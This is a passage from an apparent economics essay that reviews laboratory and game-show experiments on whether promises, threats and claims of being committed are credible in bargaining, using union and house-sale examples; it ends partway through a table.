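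But the guesses may result from the decision. A woman who has decided to roll may assume that other people can see she is the kind of person who would. Her guess would then be high even if A's expectations did not influence her.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change the promise without changing the listener's expectations. Vanberg did this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), with 192 students in Jena. Pairs of students exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. A random draw then made one member of each pair a dictator, who faced B's choice with euros in place of dollars. Vanberg gave half of the dictators a new partner from another pair. He told the dictators about the switch and let them read any promise the new partner had already received. The partners knew that a switch was possible, but not whether it had happened.

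A partner who had received a promise therefore expected the same treatment from either dictator. If dictators only want to avoid disappointing people, they should roll equally often for a partner they had made a promise to and for one who had received the same promise from someone else. The table covers the dictators who had made a promise, and its last column gives their average estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the partner expected them to roll.

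| Partner facing the dictator | Dictators who rolled | Estimate of partner's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| The person she had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| Someone another student had promised | 54% | 0.76 |
| Someone who had received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

Dictators rolled much more often for a partner they had promised than for a stranger who had received a promise from someone else, although they thought both expected nearly as much. They rolled for strangers at almost the same rate whether or not the stranger had received a promise, even though they knew that a promise raised the stranger's expectations. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their word.

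The few dictators who had made no promise rolled 52% of the time for their original partner, no more than for a stranger. This suggests that promisers did not favor their original partner simply because they had grown fond of the person they had written to. Friendly contact should have made those who had not promised more generous too, though people who avoid promising may also be less sociable.

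Vanberg's result matters to anyone who bargains with an organisation. If a union's new leader feels no more bound by her predecessor's assurances than the dictators in his experiment felt by a stranger's promises, a manager should ask her to repeat those assurances herself.

The expectations account has since gained some support. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied what promisors believed the other person expected of them, and this changed how generously the promisors behaved. They propose a model of conditional guilt aversion, in which a person's guilt about disappointing someone depends on whether she has made him a promise. The model is also consistent with Vanberg's result, because a dictator who faces a new partner would be disappointing expectations that someone else's promise had raised.

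Both findings can be right, since one experiment varied who had made the promise and the other varied how much the listener expected. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Promises, Expectations & Causation* that no earlier study had varied promises and expectations independently in a single design. *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms* (2021) attributes the force of informal promises to social norms. This seems closer to Vanberg's account, but norms also affect what listeners expect, so it doesn't settle the question.

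People may keep promises to avoid guilt over disappointing the listener, or because they dislike breaking their word. The difference matters most when the listener is sceptical. If a buyer tells the seller he doesn't believe she will repair the roof, she won't feel guilty about disappointing him, but she will still dislike breaking her word. A speaker whose claims people already doubt is therefore more credible if Vanberg is right that people keep promises because they dislike breaking their word.

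### Promising that a fact is true

People also attach promises to reports of fact, as when a seller says "I promise you, I've signed a contract." Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues (2009), in *The Aversion to Lying*, tested whether this makes the report more reliable. Students in Stockholm took a test and received a score from 1 to 100. Each then played a seller seeking a contract with a buyer who couldn't see the score. A contract paid the seller 50 kronor, about $7. The buyer got 50 kronor for refusing the contract, and for accepting it got 100 if the score was above 70 and nothing otherwise. Seven in ten sellers scored 70 or below, which gave them a reason to lie.

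Any seller could stay silent. Sellers who sent a message had to fill in the blank in "My score is X" in one group and in "I solemnly promise that my score is X" in another, while a third group could write whatever they liked. The third column of the table is a calculation of what a buyer should believe if every high scorer claims a high score and low scorers lie at the observed rate.

| Message | Low scorers who lied | Chance that a claim of a high score is true | Contracts that paid off for the buyer |
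|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 77% | 36% | 39% |
| Solemn promise | 64% | 40% | 42% |
| Own words | 40% | 52% | 55% |

A buyer should accept a contract if the chance of a high score is above 50%. The solemn promise brought buyers only a little closer to that threshold, and the 13-point difference in lying was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.147). It was significant only among students from outside the Stockholm School of Economics. Letting sellers write their own message had a larger effect and raised the chance of a high score to just above 50%.

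Lundquist and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to lie in words they have composed themselves, or that they take a ready-made false sentence as an invitation to use it. Four sellers who could write freely wrote "I promise" or "I swear", and all four were telling the truth. That is too few to prove anything, but it suggests that volunteering a promise may be better evidence of honesty than agreeing to one. A buyer may learn more by asking the seller to explain her contract in her own words than by asking her to sign a prepared declaration.

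The experiment also tested whether bigger lies are harder to tell. A seller with a score of 65 had to exaggerate by only a few points to pass the cut-off, while a seller with a score of 10 had to exaggerate by more than 60. Each extra point of true score made lying about 0.4 percentage points more likely, or 20 percentage points over a 50-point range of scores. This agrees with Kartik's assumption that lying costs grow with the distance from the truth. If it holds for bargaining, a seller who really can't go below $18,500 is more likely to claim a limit of $19,000 than one who could go down to $16,000. The effect was only marginally significant once Lundquist and colleagues controlled for sex, university and the order of play. Low-scoring students may also differ from high-scoring ones in ways that affect their honesty.

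Larger samples give clearer evidence that a promise to tell the truth has a modest effect. Ekström, Bjorvatn and colleagues (2025), in *Making a promise increases the moral cost of lying*, ran three experiments with representative samples totalling 7,200 people in Norway and the United States. Participants thought of a number from 1 to 6, rolled a die and could win $100 by saying that the two matched, which nobody could check. About a quarter were willing to lie, and a promise reduced that share by 7 percentage points, or a quarter. These figures imply a fall from about 28% to 21%, which would make people who guessed right 4.8 times as likely to claim a match as people who guessed wrong, up from 3.6 times. Participants reported moments after promising, so they could keep their word simply by not lying.

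### Reports and promises in the same game

The experiments so far differ in stakes, players and wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the kind of claim. *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2013) puts both kinds into one game. Two players each decide whether to contribute to a joint project, and a computer picks one of three earnings tables. In the low table, contributing wastes 40 points. In the high table, it benefits both players. In the middle table, a player who contributes loses 10 points and the other player gains 60.

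Only one player sees which table applies, and she sends the other a message before he decides. He should contribute if he thinks the table is either middle or high, with equal probability. Under the middle table, she does best if he contributes and she doesn't.

Some informed players could only report which payoff table was in use. When it was the middle one, 21% said so and 75% claimed it was the high one. Others could only announce their own choice, in words meaning "I contribute" or "I do not contribute". With the middle table, 41% of them did what they announced, about twice the share who reported the table truthfully, though this difference just missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.06). Players who announced their own choice also contributed significantly more often than those who reported the table, 33% compared with 14% (p = 0.03).

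Players who said "I contribute" may have lied less because honesty required a smaller sacrifice from them. They could avoid lying by giving up 10 points, whereas a player who admitted that the table was the middle one risked losing the other's contribution, worth 60. Alternatively, people may treat "I contribute" as a promise and dislike breaking it.

To test whether the promise itself mattered, Serra-Garcia and colleagues ran another treatment in which players first made their choice and then reported it, saying either "I have contributed" or "I have not contributed". They could still avoid lying for 10 points. Only 18% contributed in the middle table, close to the 14% among those who spoke about the table. Yet 88% claimed to have contributed, so at least 70% lied. Serra-Garcia and colleagues concluded that the promise made the difference.

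That conclusion fits Vanberg's findings, but their percentages raise a difficulty. In the middle table, 73% of the players who spoke about their own choice said they would contribute, 33% contributed and 41% did as they had said. So about 32% of those who said they would contribute did, as did about 35% of those who had said they wouldn't. If a dislike of breaking promises had produced the extra contributions, they should have come mainly from players who had promised them. Few players said they wouldn't contribute, so the 35% figure is unreliable, and the drop from 33% to 18% was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.06). The experiment supports the idea of an implicit promise but doesn't establish it.

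Listeners didn't trust the announcements any more than the reports. They contributed 53% of the time after hearing "I contribute" and 61% of the time after a report that the table was the high one. They contributed 39% of the time when they heard nothing and 88% when they could see that the other player had contributed.

The promises in this game were also much weaker than those in Santa Barbara, where 79% of promisers kept their word. The Santa Barbara subjects wrote their own messages and played once, while the subjects in this game picked from two prepared sentences and played 21 rounds with changing partners. The figures for this game come from the later rounds, when subjects had learned how it worked. A listener should therefore put more weight on a promise someone volunteers in her own words than on a standard phrase that everyone in a market uses.

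Overall, the evidence supports trusting a promise about one's own conduct somewhat more than a report of fact, because people sometimes do what they said they would to avoid breaking their word. That advantage depends on how much it costs to keep the promise. In all of these games, keeping the promise cost a few dollars at most and helped the listener, so a kind person had a second reason to do it.

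If a seller says "I will not go below $19,000" and the buyer offers $18,000, she can keep her word only by giving up a sale that would leave her $2,000 better off, and keeping it does the buyer no good. If she sincerely meant to hold firm when she spoke, she did not lie, even if she later gives in. The buyer therefore probably has more reason to rely on a report that she is already bound than on an announcement that she won't give in.

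## Threats and claims of being unable to back down

A seller who keeps her promise to repair a roof helps the buyer. A union leader who carries out a strike threat hurts the manager and usually her own members too, and she makes the threat hoping she'll never have to carry it out. How people treat promises may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat threats.

Suppose an unbound leader is deciding whether to falsely tell the manager that her members have voted to strike. As before, she gains 10 if he grants the raise. He gets 4 if he grants it and 10 if he refuses and she backs down. The table shows how much each motive for honesty would reduce her payoff from lying, depending on how he responds.

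| Motive | He grants the raise | He refuses and she backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of false statements | Full cost | Full cost |
| Guilt at disappointing him | Little or none | None |
| Concern for his payoff | Depends on his loss, here 6 | None |
| Wish not to look like a liar | He may suspect her | He probably concludes that she lied |

A dislike of false statements costs her the same either way, because she pays when she speaks.

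Guilt discourages false promises much more than false threats, because a threat lowers what the listener expects. If the manager believes in the strike vote, he expects 4, grants the raise and gets 4. Even if he had expected the 6 he averages by refusing everyone, he would fall short by only 2. With a guilt sensitivity of 0.5, guilt would lower the leader's payoff by 1, against a gain of 10.

Guilt can even weaken a threat. If the manager refuses, a strike would leave him with −10, so a leader who hates to disappoint people has an extra reason to call it off.

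Battigalli and colleagues describe a variant called guilt from blame, in which a person feels worse the more the other player thinks she meant to hurt him. A successful bluff also avoids this guilt, because a manager who believes the claim about the vote will blame the members.

The leader's concern for the manager depends on how much he loses by yielding. He loses 6 here while she gains 10, so concern alone would stop her only if she cared more about his money than her own. When people haggle over a price, one side's loss equals the other's gain, and in Gneezy's dictator game only 9% of people gave up $10 to spare someone else a $10 loss. Concern is more likely to stop a threat that would cost the listener far more than it brings the speaker.

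The leader's wish not to look like a liar matters mainly if the manager refuses and she backs down, because a bluff that works is never exposed. Even then she may be able to explain the change, for instance by saying that she has persuaded the members to reconsider. Some of the discomfort may come earlier, since Abeler and colleagues found that people mind being suspected of lying. But staying silent would reveal that she has no vote behind her, and looking weak may bother her more than being suspected.

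Image concern can also make a false claim partly true. A leader who has publicly lied about a strike vote may find backing down so humiliating that she calls the strike after all. Schelling's point about public declarations applies to her despite the lie.

So if the leader has no sympathy for the manager and expects him to yield, little apart from a dislike of lying will stop her from inventing a vote. That dislike restrains her less if she only says "we will strike", because she can mean it when she says it.

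### Threats and promises in a hold-up game

Ellingsen and Johannesson tested announcements of this kind with students in Stockholm in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004). A seller could invest 60 kronor, then about $8, to create 100 kronor. If she did, the buyer proposed how to divide the 100. The seller could then accept or reject the proposal. If she rejected it, both got nothing and she lost her 60 kronor. Each pair played once, anonymously.

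Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once the seller has spent her money, a selfish buyer can offer her almost nothing, and a selfish seller will take it because it's better than zero. She should foresee this and not invest. A fair-minded buyer would offer 80, which splits the net gain of 40 equally.

In some sessions the buyer could write to the seller before the seller decided whether to invest. In others the seller could send a message along with her investment.

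| Who could write | Sellers who invested | Average offer (kronor) | Average profit of investors (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% | 49 | −13 |
| Seller | 64% | 63 | −6 |
| Buyer | 53% | 70 | +9 |

Buyers used their messages to make promises. Ten of the 16 investments in those sessions followed an explicit promise to offer 80 or 70 kronor, and the buyers kept all ten promises.

Of the 21 sellers who invested and could send a message, nine threatened to reject anything below the split they suggested. Four buyers complied. The other five offered less, and four of those five sellers accepted. One of them took 30 after threatening to refuse anything under 80. The fifth seller carried out her threat and rejected an offer of 50.

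The samples are tiny, and one kept threat in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Even so, if people kept promises and threats equally often, a difference as large as ten out of ten against one out of five would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. But the comparison is slightly biased against threats, because sellers had to act only on threats that buyers defied, and buyers may have defied the least convincing ones.

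A referee suggested another explanation, that people can spot false messages, so only sincere promises attracted investment. Ellingsen and Johannesson doubted that anyone could detect insincerity in a short written note, since the promises sellers believed looked much like those they ignored. They conceded that settling the matter would take a different experiment.

### Why fairness weakens a threat

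Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by assuming that people dislike both going back on their word and unequal outcomes. If a seller rejects an offer of 50 kronor, she has −60 and the buyer has 0. If she accepts, she has −10 and he has 50. She is 60 behind either way, so rejecting the offer costs her 50 kronor without reducing the inequality.

In their model, the highest offer that a seller can credibly threaten to reject is

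(L + 100α) / (1 + 2α)

where L is the cost of going back on her word and α measures how much she dislikes being behind. The formula applies up to the fair offer of 80. They estimated L at about 24 kronor from the rise in buyers' offers when buyers could make promises, with a wide margin of error (4 to 44).

A seller who doesn't care about inequality (α = 0) can credibly threaten to reject offers up to 24 kronor. For a seller who dislikes being behind (α = 1), the limit is 41. But she would have rejected anything below 33 without making a threat, so the threat raises her limit by only 8 kronor. To make good on a threat to refuse anything below 80, the first seller would need an L of 80 and the second an L of 140.

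Concern for fairness has the opposite effect on a buyer's promise. A buyer who dislikes being ahead loses less by handing over money, so the same 24 kronor can support a larger increase in his offer. If each krona of his lead over the seller bothers him as much as losing a quarter of a krona, the increase can be as large as 48 kronor.

The threats were weak partly because the sellers were the poorer party. Ellingsen and Johannesson leave open what would happen if the stronger side made the threats, as a kidnapper does. In the model, the speaker also loses utility only if she goes back on her word, so a seller who is confident that the buyer will comply expects no such loss from making a threat. But a seller who falsely claims to be bound by a contract has lied whatever the buyer does.

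### Threats that people carried out

More people followed through in a larger experiment by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), reported in *Credible Threats*. A proposer chooses between sharing and grabbing. In one version, sharing gives him $7 and the responder $13, while grabbing gives him $17 and her $3. If he grabs, she can accept her $3 or punish him by leaving them both with nothing. In other versions, punishing costs her between $1 and $5.

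The experiment had 294 participants, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. In half the sessions the responder could write to the proposer, and 54% of the messages contained a threat to punish. The table covers the games in which the responder wrote before the proposer made any choice.

| Responder's message | Proposers who shared | Grabs that the responder punished |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 66% | 43% |
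| Anything else | 46% | 18% |

Threats were some evidence of what a responder would do. Among responders whose partners grabbed, 64% of those who punished had threatened to do so (59 of 92), compared with 34% of those who accepted (78 of 232). The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, compared with 2.8 for the promises in Santa Barbara. The ratio for threats may be too low because proposers could choose which threats to defy.

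It is less clear that making a threat changed what responders did. They punished 30% of grabs both in sessions with messages and in sessions without, as we would expect if threats only revealed who was going to punish anyway. Dufwenberg and colleagues think this comparison is misleading, because messages also changed which proposers grabbed. They prefer to look at the plans that responders reported in every round, whether or not the proposer grabbed. Messages raised the planned rate of punishment from 38% to 45% in the simple game.

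Messages changed proposers' beliefs much more than responders' intentions, raising proposers' estimates from 41% to 60%. On average, responders earned more and proposers less when messages were possible. A proposer who cares only about money should share if the chance of punishment is above 53% in the version where punishment costs $1, or 67% where it costs $5. The overall punishment rate after a threat was 43%, too low to justify sharing in any version, although responders may have punished more often where it cost less.

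Cost probably explains part of the contrast with the Stockholm results. In the sessions with messages, responders punished half of the grabs when punishing cost them $1 or $2, but only 20% when it cost $5. Four of the Stockholm sellers who gave in would have had to throw away tens of kronor after spending 60.

Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute the punishment to anger, which they model as

u = own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money

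Frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the best she can still get, and θ measures how strongly it makes her want to hurt the other player. In the version where she gets $13 if he shares, she expects $13 if she has made a threat and thinks it will work. If he grabs anyway, the best she can get is $3, so her frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to her and punishing is worth 0, so she punishes if θ is above about 0.018. If she had expected him to grab, she would feel no frustration and would accept the $3.

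A dislike of going back on one's word would also make threateners punish more often, so either that or anger could explain the difference between 43% and 18%. An earlier draft, *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), has more specific evidence for anger: responders who had expected the proposer to share were more likely to punish, even after controlling for whether they had made a threat. A dislike of breaking one's word doesn't explain this effect of expectations.

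If people follow through on threats because they are angry, a threat is weakest when the speaker doubts it will work. Anger also doesn't make a factual claim more credible. The house seller may be angry enough to refuse $18,000, but her anger doesn't stop her from inventing a contract.

### Lies and threats in ultimatum bargaining

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003), in *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, gave each side information that the other lacked, so players could lie about facts as well as make threats. Players could later discover a lie and punish it.

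Both lies and threats changed the offers people made and how others responded, in the short and the long term. According to Dufwenberg and colleagues' 2019 draft, responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were also more likely to reject low ones, so their threats were partly informative too. The effect went in the same direction as in *Credible Threats*, where carrying out a threat was also costly.

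People seem to lie less about facts when they are more likely to be exposed. Boles, Croson and Murnighan, in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that players deceived more when their private information would stay secret. Proposers deceived most when they had the most to gain. Responders rejected offers from exposed liars more often than similar offers from truthful proposers, but exposure had little effect on how the liars behaved afterwards. In Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal's *Lying about the price* (2014), proposers could tell responders the size of an offer, and they exaggerated less when responders were more likely to see the actual offer.

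This is a reason to doubt claims of being bound. A responder who is lied to about an offer finds out when he sees it, but a manager who is lied to about a strike vote may find out only if he refuses the union leader's demand, which the lie is meant to prevent.

### Where everyone expects a bluff

Some settings permit false claims of this kind. Hellmuth regarded his lie to Chan as part of bluffing in poker, and leading manuals on the game encourage such lies, as Battigalli and colleagues note. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that the same may be true to some extent of used-car sales, politicians' promises and testimony in traffic court, although people there may dislike lying and do it for the money.

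The American Bar Association tolerates posturing under a written version of this convention. Rule 4.1 of its model rules forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact, but the official comment ordinarily exempts estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party would accept, citing "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". Hope Todd, in an ethics column for the D.C. Bar, writes that the rule "permits a degree of guile".

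The law firm Stinson considers a lawyer who wants to say that $12 a share is "all I will offer" when her client has authorised $15. She would be falsely claiming that she can't go higher, and Stinson takes the comment to imply that nobody in a negotiation should rely on such statements.

The permission has limits. *Office of the General Counsel*, an article on legal ethics, explains that a lawyer may not misstate the amount of insurance cover available, or settle a case without revealing that her client has died. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives an example closer to a strike. A lawyer who knows that a benefit would cost $20 per employee, but claims it would cost more, has made a false statement of material fact.

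A convention that everyone understands "$12 is all I will offer" as an opening position removes most of the reasons to avoid a false claim. A speaker with authority to pay $15 may not feel that she is lying. She also won't feel guilty about misleading the listener or worry about her image, because he expects a bluff. Her only remaining reason to avoid the claim is concern for what he might lose.

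If 95% of unbound speakers bluff, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A listener who thought a speaker had a 20% chance of being bound would raise that estimate to 21% after hearing the claim. This hurts speakers who really are bound, because listeners can't tell their true claims from bluffs. It also hurts newcomers who don't know that bluffing is the convention and believe what they hear.

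A convention that permits some false statements can still leave others informative, such as a lawyer's report of what her client's board decided. This works only while both sides agree on which statements the convention covers, and a union leader and a manager have no official comment that specifies them.

### From laboratory threats to claims of being bound

In the Stockholm and Virginia Tech experiments, only a speaker's own state of mind committed her to carrying out a threat. Nobody had a strike vote or a signed contract, so nobody could tell the truth or lie about having one. The likelihood ratio of 1.9 is therefore evidence about statements like "I will punish you", but it provides very little evidence about claims like "I have bound myself".

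A direct test would bind some speakers at random, which none of the experiments described here does. In the hold-up game, a computer could reject any offer below 80 kronor on behalf of one seller in five. The experimenter would tell the buyers this proportion but not which sellers were bound, and each seller could then say whether she was. The share of unbound sellers who claimed to be bound would give the likelihood ratio.

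The Madrid experiment with coloured circles is probably the best substitute, because neither concern for the listener nor guilt can explain why about 39% of students there told the truth. If 39% of unbound leaders refused to invent a strike vote, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, and the manager's estimate of the probability that the leader is bound would rise from 20% to 29%, just short of the 30% at which he should grant the raise.

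The rate of about a half in sender-receiver games would take him past the threshold. But some of those senders probably told the truth to avoid hurting the receiver, and a union leader has less reason to avoid hurting a manager. The Madrid figure may be too high for a leader who stands to gain much more than a euro and thinks the manager deserves to lose. It may also be too low, because inventing a vote by hundreds of members is a more serious lie than naming the wrong colour.

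## Vague wording and how listeners respond

A seller who isn't bound by any commitment and won't lie can still mislead a buyer. When the buyer offers $18,000, she can say "I have obligations to other people", which is true of nearly everyone, and then ask whether he knows what it costs to break a contract. If he concludes that she has signed one, she has deceived him without lying.

In theory, vague wording could make an aversion to lying useless. Sobel shows that if a language has a phrase for every set of possibilities, speakers in a cheap-talk game can reach any outcome of the standard theory by leaving things out, without saying anything false, at least where they don't choose their messages at random. A seller who can't go below $19,000 and a seller who would take $16,000 could both truthfully say "My lowest price is somewhere between $16,000 and $19,000", and the buyer would learn nothing.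 Honesty helps the buyer only if sellers who can't go lower choose to be more precise.

Psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. PsyPost reports a survey in which more than half of the executives in an advanced negotiation course at Harvard Business School admitted paltering in some or most of their negotiations. In the experiments that followed, people preferred paltering to outright lying.

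### When people may leave things out

In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) measured how much vague messages replace lies. They used the same low, middle and high earnings tables as in their experiment on reports and promises, but here the leader, who knew which table applied, moved first. The follower saw whether she had contributed and read her message before deciding whether to contribute himself. Under the middle table, his contribution benefits her but costs him money, so she has a reason to hide that this table applies.

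In one treatment, the leader had to name a single table. In the other, she could also name two or all three, or leave the message blank. Each treatment had 32 participants, who played 21 rounds.

| Leader's message | Middle table, one table only | Middle table, vagueness allowed | High table, one table only | High table, vagueness allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 63% | 28% | 91% | 78% |
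| "Middle" | 28% | 28% | 8% | 2% |
| "Low" | 8% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Several tables, or blank | – | 40% | – | 19% |

When the middle table applied, 72% of leaders named a wrong table if they had to name one, and 32% did so if they could be vague. The share who admitted that it was the middle table was 28% either way, so the vague messages seem to have replaced lies rather than truthful messages. Concern for the follower can't explain this, since leaders who send vague messages are after the same result as leaders who send false ones. Many leaders apparently disliked lying enough to avoid it when that lost them no points, but not enough to give up the points.

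The option to be vague also made "high" a more reliable claim. Leaders who had to name one table said "high" 1.4 times as often when it was true as when the middle table applied. When they could be vague, the ratio was 2.8, because many who would otherwise have lied sent a vague message instead. Only four separate groups played each treatment, so these figures are rough.

The vague leaders would have revealed nothing if leaders with the high table had been equally vague. Serra-Garcia and colleagues had predicted that players would settle on this, but most leaders who had the high table said so.

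Followers should have been suspicious when a leader contributed and said "middle or high". Contributing gains a follower 20 points under the high table and loses 10 under the middle one, so it makes sense only if the high table has at least a one-in-three chance. The published percentages imply 15 such rounds, and the high table applied in only two of them. A blank message was less suspicious, because the high table applied in 9 of the 22 rounds in which a leader contributed and left the message blank. Followers contributed about as often as they did in a treatment without messages, and Serra-Garcia and colleagues concluded that they didn't realise what leaders were hiding with vague messages.

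### Wording that a speaker can defend later

The stakes in that experiment were about €14 a person. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) studies a television game show with much larger sums. In shows of this kind, two finalists talk and then secretly choose whether to share a jackpot or take it. If both share, each gets half. If only one takes it, that finalist gets everything, and if both take it, neither gets anything.

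Turmunkh and colleagues sorted the finalists' statements into four kinds, by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. A house seller could make all four kinds of statement.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I will not sell for less than $19,000." | "I will not sell for less than $19,000 if I can help it." |
| Implicit | "Nobody in my position would sell for less than $19,000." | "As things stand, $19,000 sounds like the right sort of price." |

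If a seller plans to accept $18,000, only the explicit, unconditional sentence in the top left is clearly a lie. She can later defend the conditional sentences as true, and she can say that the implicit ones were never about her own plans. Finalists who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to share the jackpot, as we would expect if people who intend to take the money but dislike lying look for words they can defend.

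A plain statement can still be a lie. Priceonomics' *How do you convince someone you're honest?* describes an episode of the British show *Golden Balls* in which the contestant Nick said he would take the whole £13,600 and give his opponent, Ibrahim, half of it after the show. Ibrahim chose to share, since taking the money too would have left them both with nothing. Nick had secretly chosen to share as well, so each won £6,800. *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"* (Brams and Mor, 2019) analyses the episode as a lie that produced cooperation. Nick's false commitment claim was effective, but it did Ibrahim no harm and may have been easier to make for that reason.

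### Asking for a plain answer

A buyer who hears a hint can ask, "Have you signed a contract that costs you money if you sell for less than $19,000?" A seller who has signed one can say yes, but a seller who hasn't must lie, admit there is no contract, or dodge the question.

How much the buyer learns from an evasive reply depends on how readily bound sellers answer directly. Suppose again that one seller in five is bound and that half of the unbound sellers would lie and say yes.

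| Bound sellers who say yes | Chance she is bound after a yes | Chance she is bound after any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32% | 2% |
| 60% | 23% | 17% |
| 40% | 17% | 23% |

In the first row, the buyer can tell for certain from a refusal whether the seller is bound. In the last row, a seller who refuses to answer is more likely to be bound than one who says yes. That could happen if most such contracts were confidential, or if lawyers told their clients not to discuss them. The buyer can make it easier for bound sellers to answer plainly by saying that he doesn't need to see the contract or know who the other party is.

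Asking also has a drawback. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) studied another set of televised games of this type and found that the promises players made when the presenter asked them outright did not predict whether they would share. The 40 percent of players who volunteered a promise to share were 50 percentage points more likely to do so than the rest.

*A Public Dilemma* (2006), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported that 40% of players shared. If that rate applies here too, about 70% of players who volunteered a promise shared, compared with about 20% of the others, which makes the likelihood ratio for a volunteered promise about 3.5. The ratio for a promise given on request was about 1.

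Belot and colleagues suggest that people don't like to volunteer a lie but may not mind telling one when someone asks. It may also be that everybody promises because refusing would reveal that they don't plan to cooperate. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, a summary of a laboratory study, fits the second explanation. People in the study cooperated just as much when they could send messages but not promises, which suggests that promises are mainly something cooperative people like to send. If everyone has to send a promise, it no longer shows who is cooperative.

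A required promise may still change what people do. In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) ran an online game in which five players gained only if each in turn kept cooperating. Cooperation rose substantially when everyone had to make a costless promise. A buyer who wants the roof repaired might therefore ask for a promise.

It isn't clear how far the game-show result applies to a buyer who asks about a contract. The presenter asked about a future choice, so a player could say yes while still making up his mind, whereas the seller already knows whether she signed something last month. The buyer's safest course is probably to notice what she says before he asks.

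### How well listeners judge claims

Listeners can often learn more from what senders say than standard theory implies. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang reported in 2006 that senders in their experiments revealed more than they would in equilibrium, a pattern they called overcommunication. Serra-Garcia and colleagues found the same pattern among leaders who announced good news when in equilibrium they would have kept it vague.

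However, people are poor at telling which individual speakers are lying. In a 2006 review of studies with more than 24,000 judges, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people classified statements correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. An honest seller is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely as a lying one to seem sincere, so a sincere manner would raise the buyer's estimate that the seller is telling the truth from 20% to 22%.

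Some experiments are slightly more encouraging. In the two gossip studies in *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, people were more inclined to believe honest gossip than dishonest gossip. They treated gossipers better when they believed them, but honest gossipers didn't always get better treatment. PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* describes four experiments in which messages meant to be truthful persuaded readers more than messages meant to be false. Readers can compare such messages with what they already know, but a buyer knows nothing about the seller's contracts.

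Listeners also don't seem to adjust their trust to how reliable a claim is. About 80% of the receivers in Gneezy's deception game followed the message. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, 90% of players ignored announcements that the other player would cooperate. In the televised games, a promise predicted the speaker's own choice well, but *A Public Dilemma* found no relation between a promise and the other player's choice. A purely selfish finalist has no reason to respond, because he never loses by taking the jackpot. But the 40% who shared can't all have been selfish, and one would expect them to care whether the other player would share too.

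### What happens to a liar who is found out

Listeners who can't detect a lie in advance may still punish it afterwards. In Brandts and Charness's *Truth or Consequences* (2003), 212 students at Berkeley played a game in which a sender announced whether she would act favourably or unfavourably towards a receiver. If she then acted favourably, she got $9 and he got $13.50. If she acted unfavourably, she got $18 and he got $4.50, but he could then cut both payments to $3, which cost him $1.50 and her $15.

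| How receivers chose | Punished after a truthful announcement | Punished after a false announcement |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, for either action | 12% | 28% |
| After learning what the sender did | 27% | 56% |

Deception more than doubled the rate of punishment in both versions. Receivers lost the same amount whether or not the sender had lied, and nearly all of them made the same opening move whatever she announced, so the lie hadn't misled them into a different move. They seem to have objected to the lie itself. Senders who lied before acting unfavourably earned on average $2.25 less in the first version, and about $3.50 less in the second, than senders who truthfully announced the unfavourable action. The samples are small (only 16 receivers in the second version could punish an exposed lie), but the difference is significant when Brandts and Charness pool the two versions.

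This threat of punishment could deter some lies even without lying aversion. The house seller risked nothing when she bluffed, because a buyer who didn't believe her would still pay $18,000. Suppose instead that a buyer who catches her is annoyed enough to pay no more than $17,000. The bluff then gains her $1,000 if it works and loses her $1,000 if it fails, so a seller who doesn't mind lying should bluff only if she expects it to work more than half the time. Vague wording may not protect her much, since PsyPost reports that people judged exposed palterers as harshly as liars and were less willing to negotiate with them again.

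But a threat that is not carried out differs from the lies that receivers punished. A union leader who announces a strike and then backs down has treated the manager better than she said she would. Some of Brandts and Charness's senders likewise announced the unfavourable action and then took the favourable one. Receivers could only reward these senders or do nothing. When they chose in advance, 23% were willing to give up money to reward such a sender, compared with 14% for a sender who had truthfully announced the favourable action. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that receivers resented the false warning.

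An invented strike vote is more likely to cause resentment because it is a false report of a fact. Brandts and Charness cite a study by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues in which 36 of 66 people playing union negotiators punished deceptive city negotiators after learning of the deception. Either way, listeners mostly punish bluffs that have already failed.

### What credulous listeners do to everyone else

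Credulous listeners make lying more profitable. To see how much, we can add them to the version of the union example in which an unbound leader gains 18 if the manager grants the raise and lying costs run from 0 to 20. Some managers now grant the raise to anyone who claims to have a strike vote. The others know how often leaders lie, and leaders can't tell which kind of manager they face.

| Credulous managers | Unbound leaders who lie | Chance that a claim is true | Claims the other managers give in to | Credulous manager's average payoff |
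|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 30% | 65% | – |
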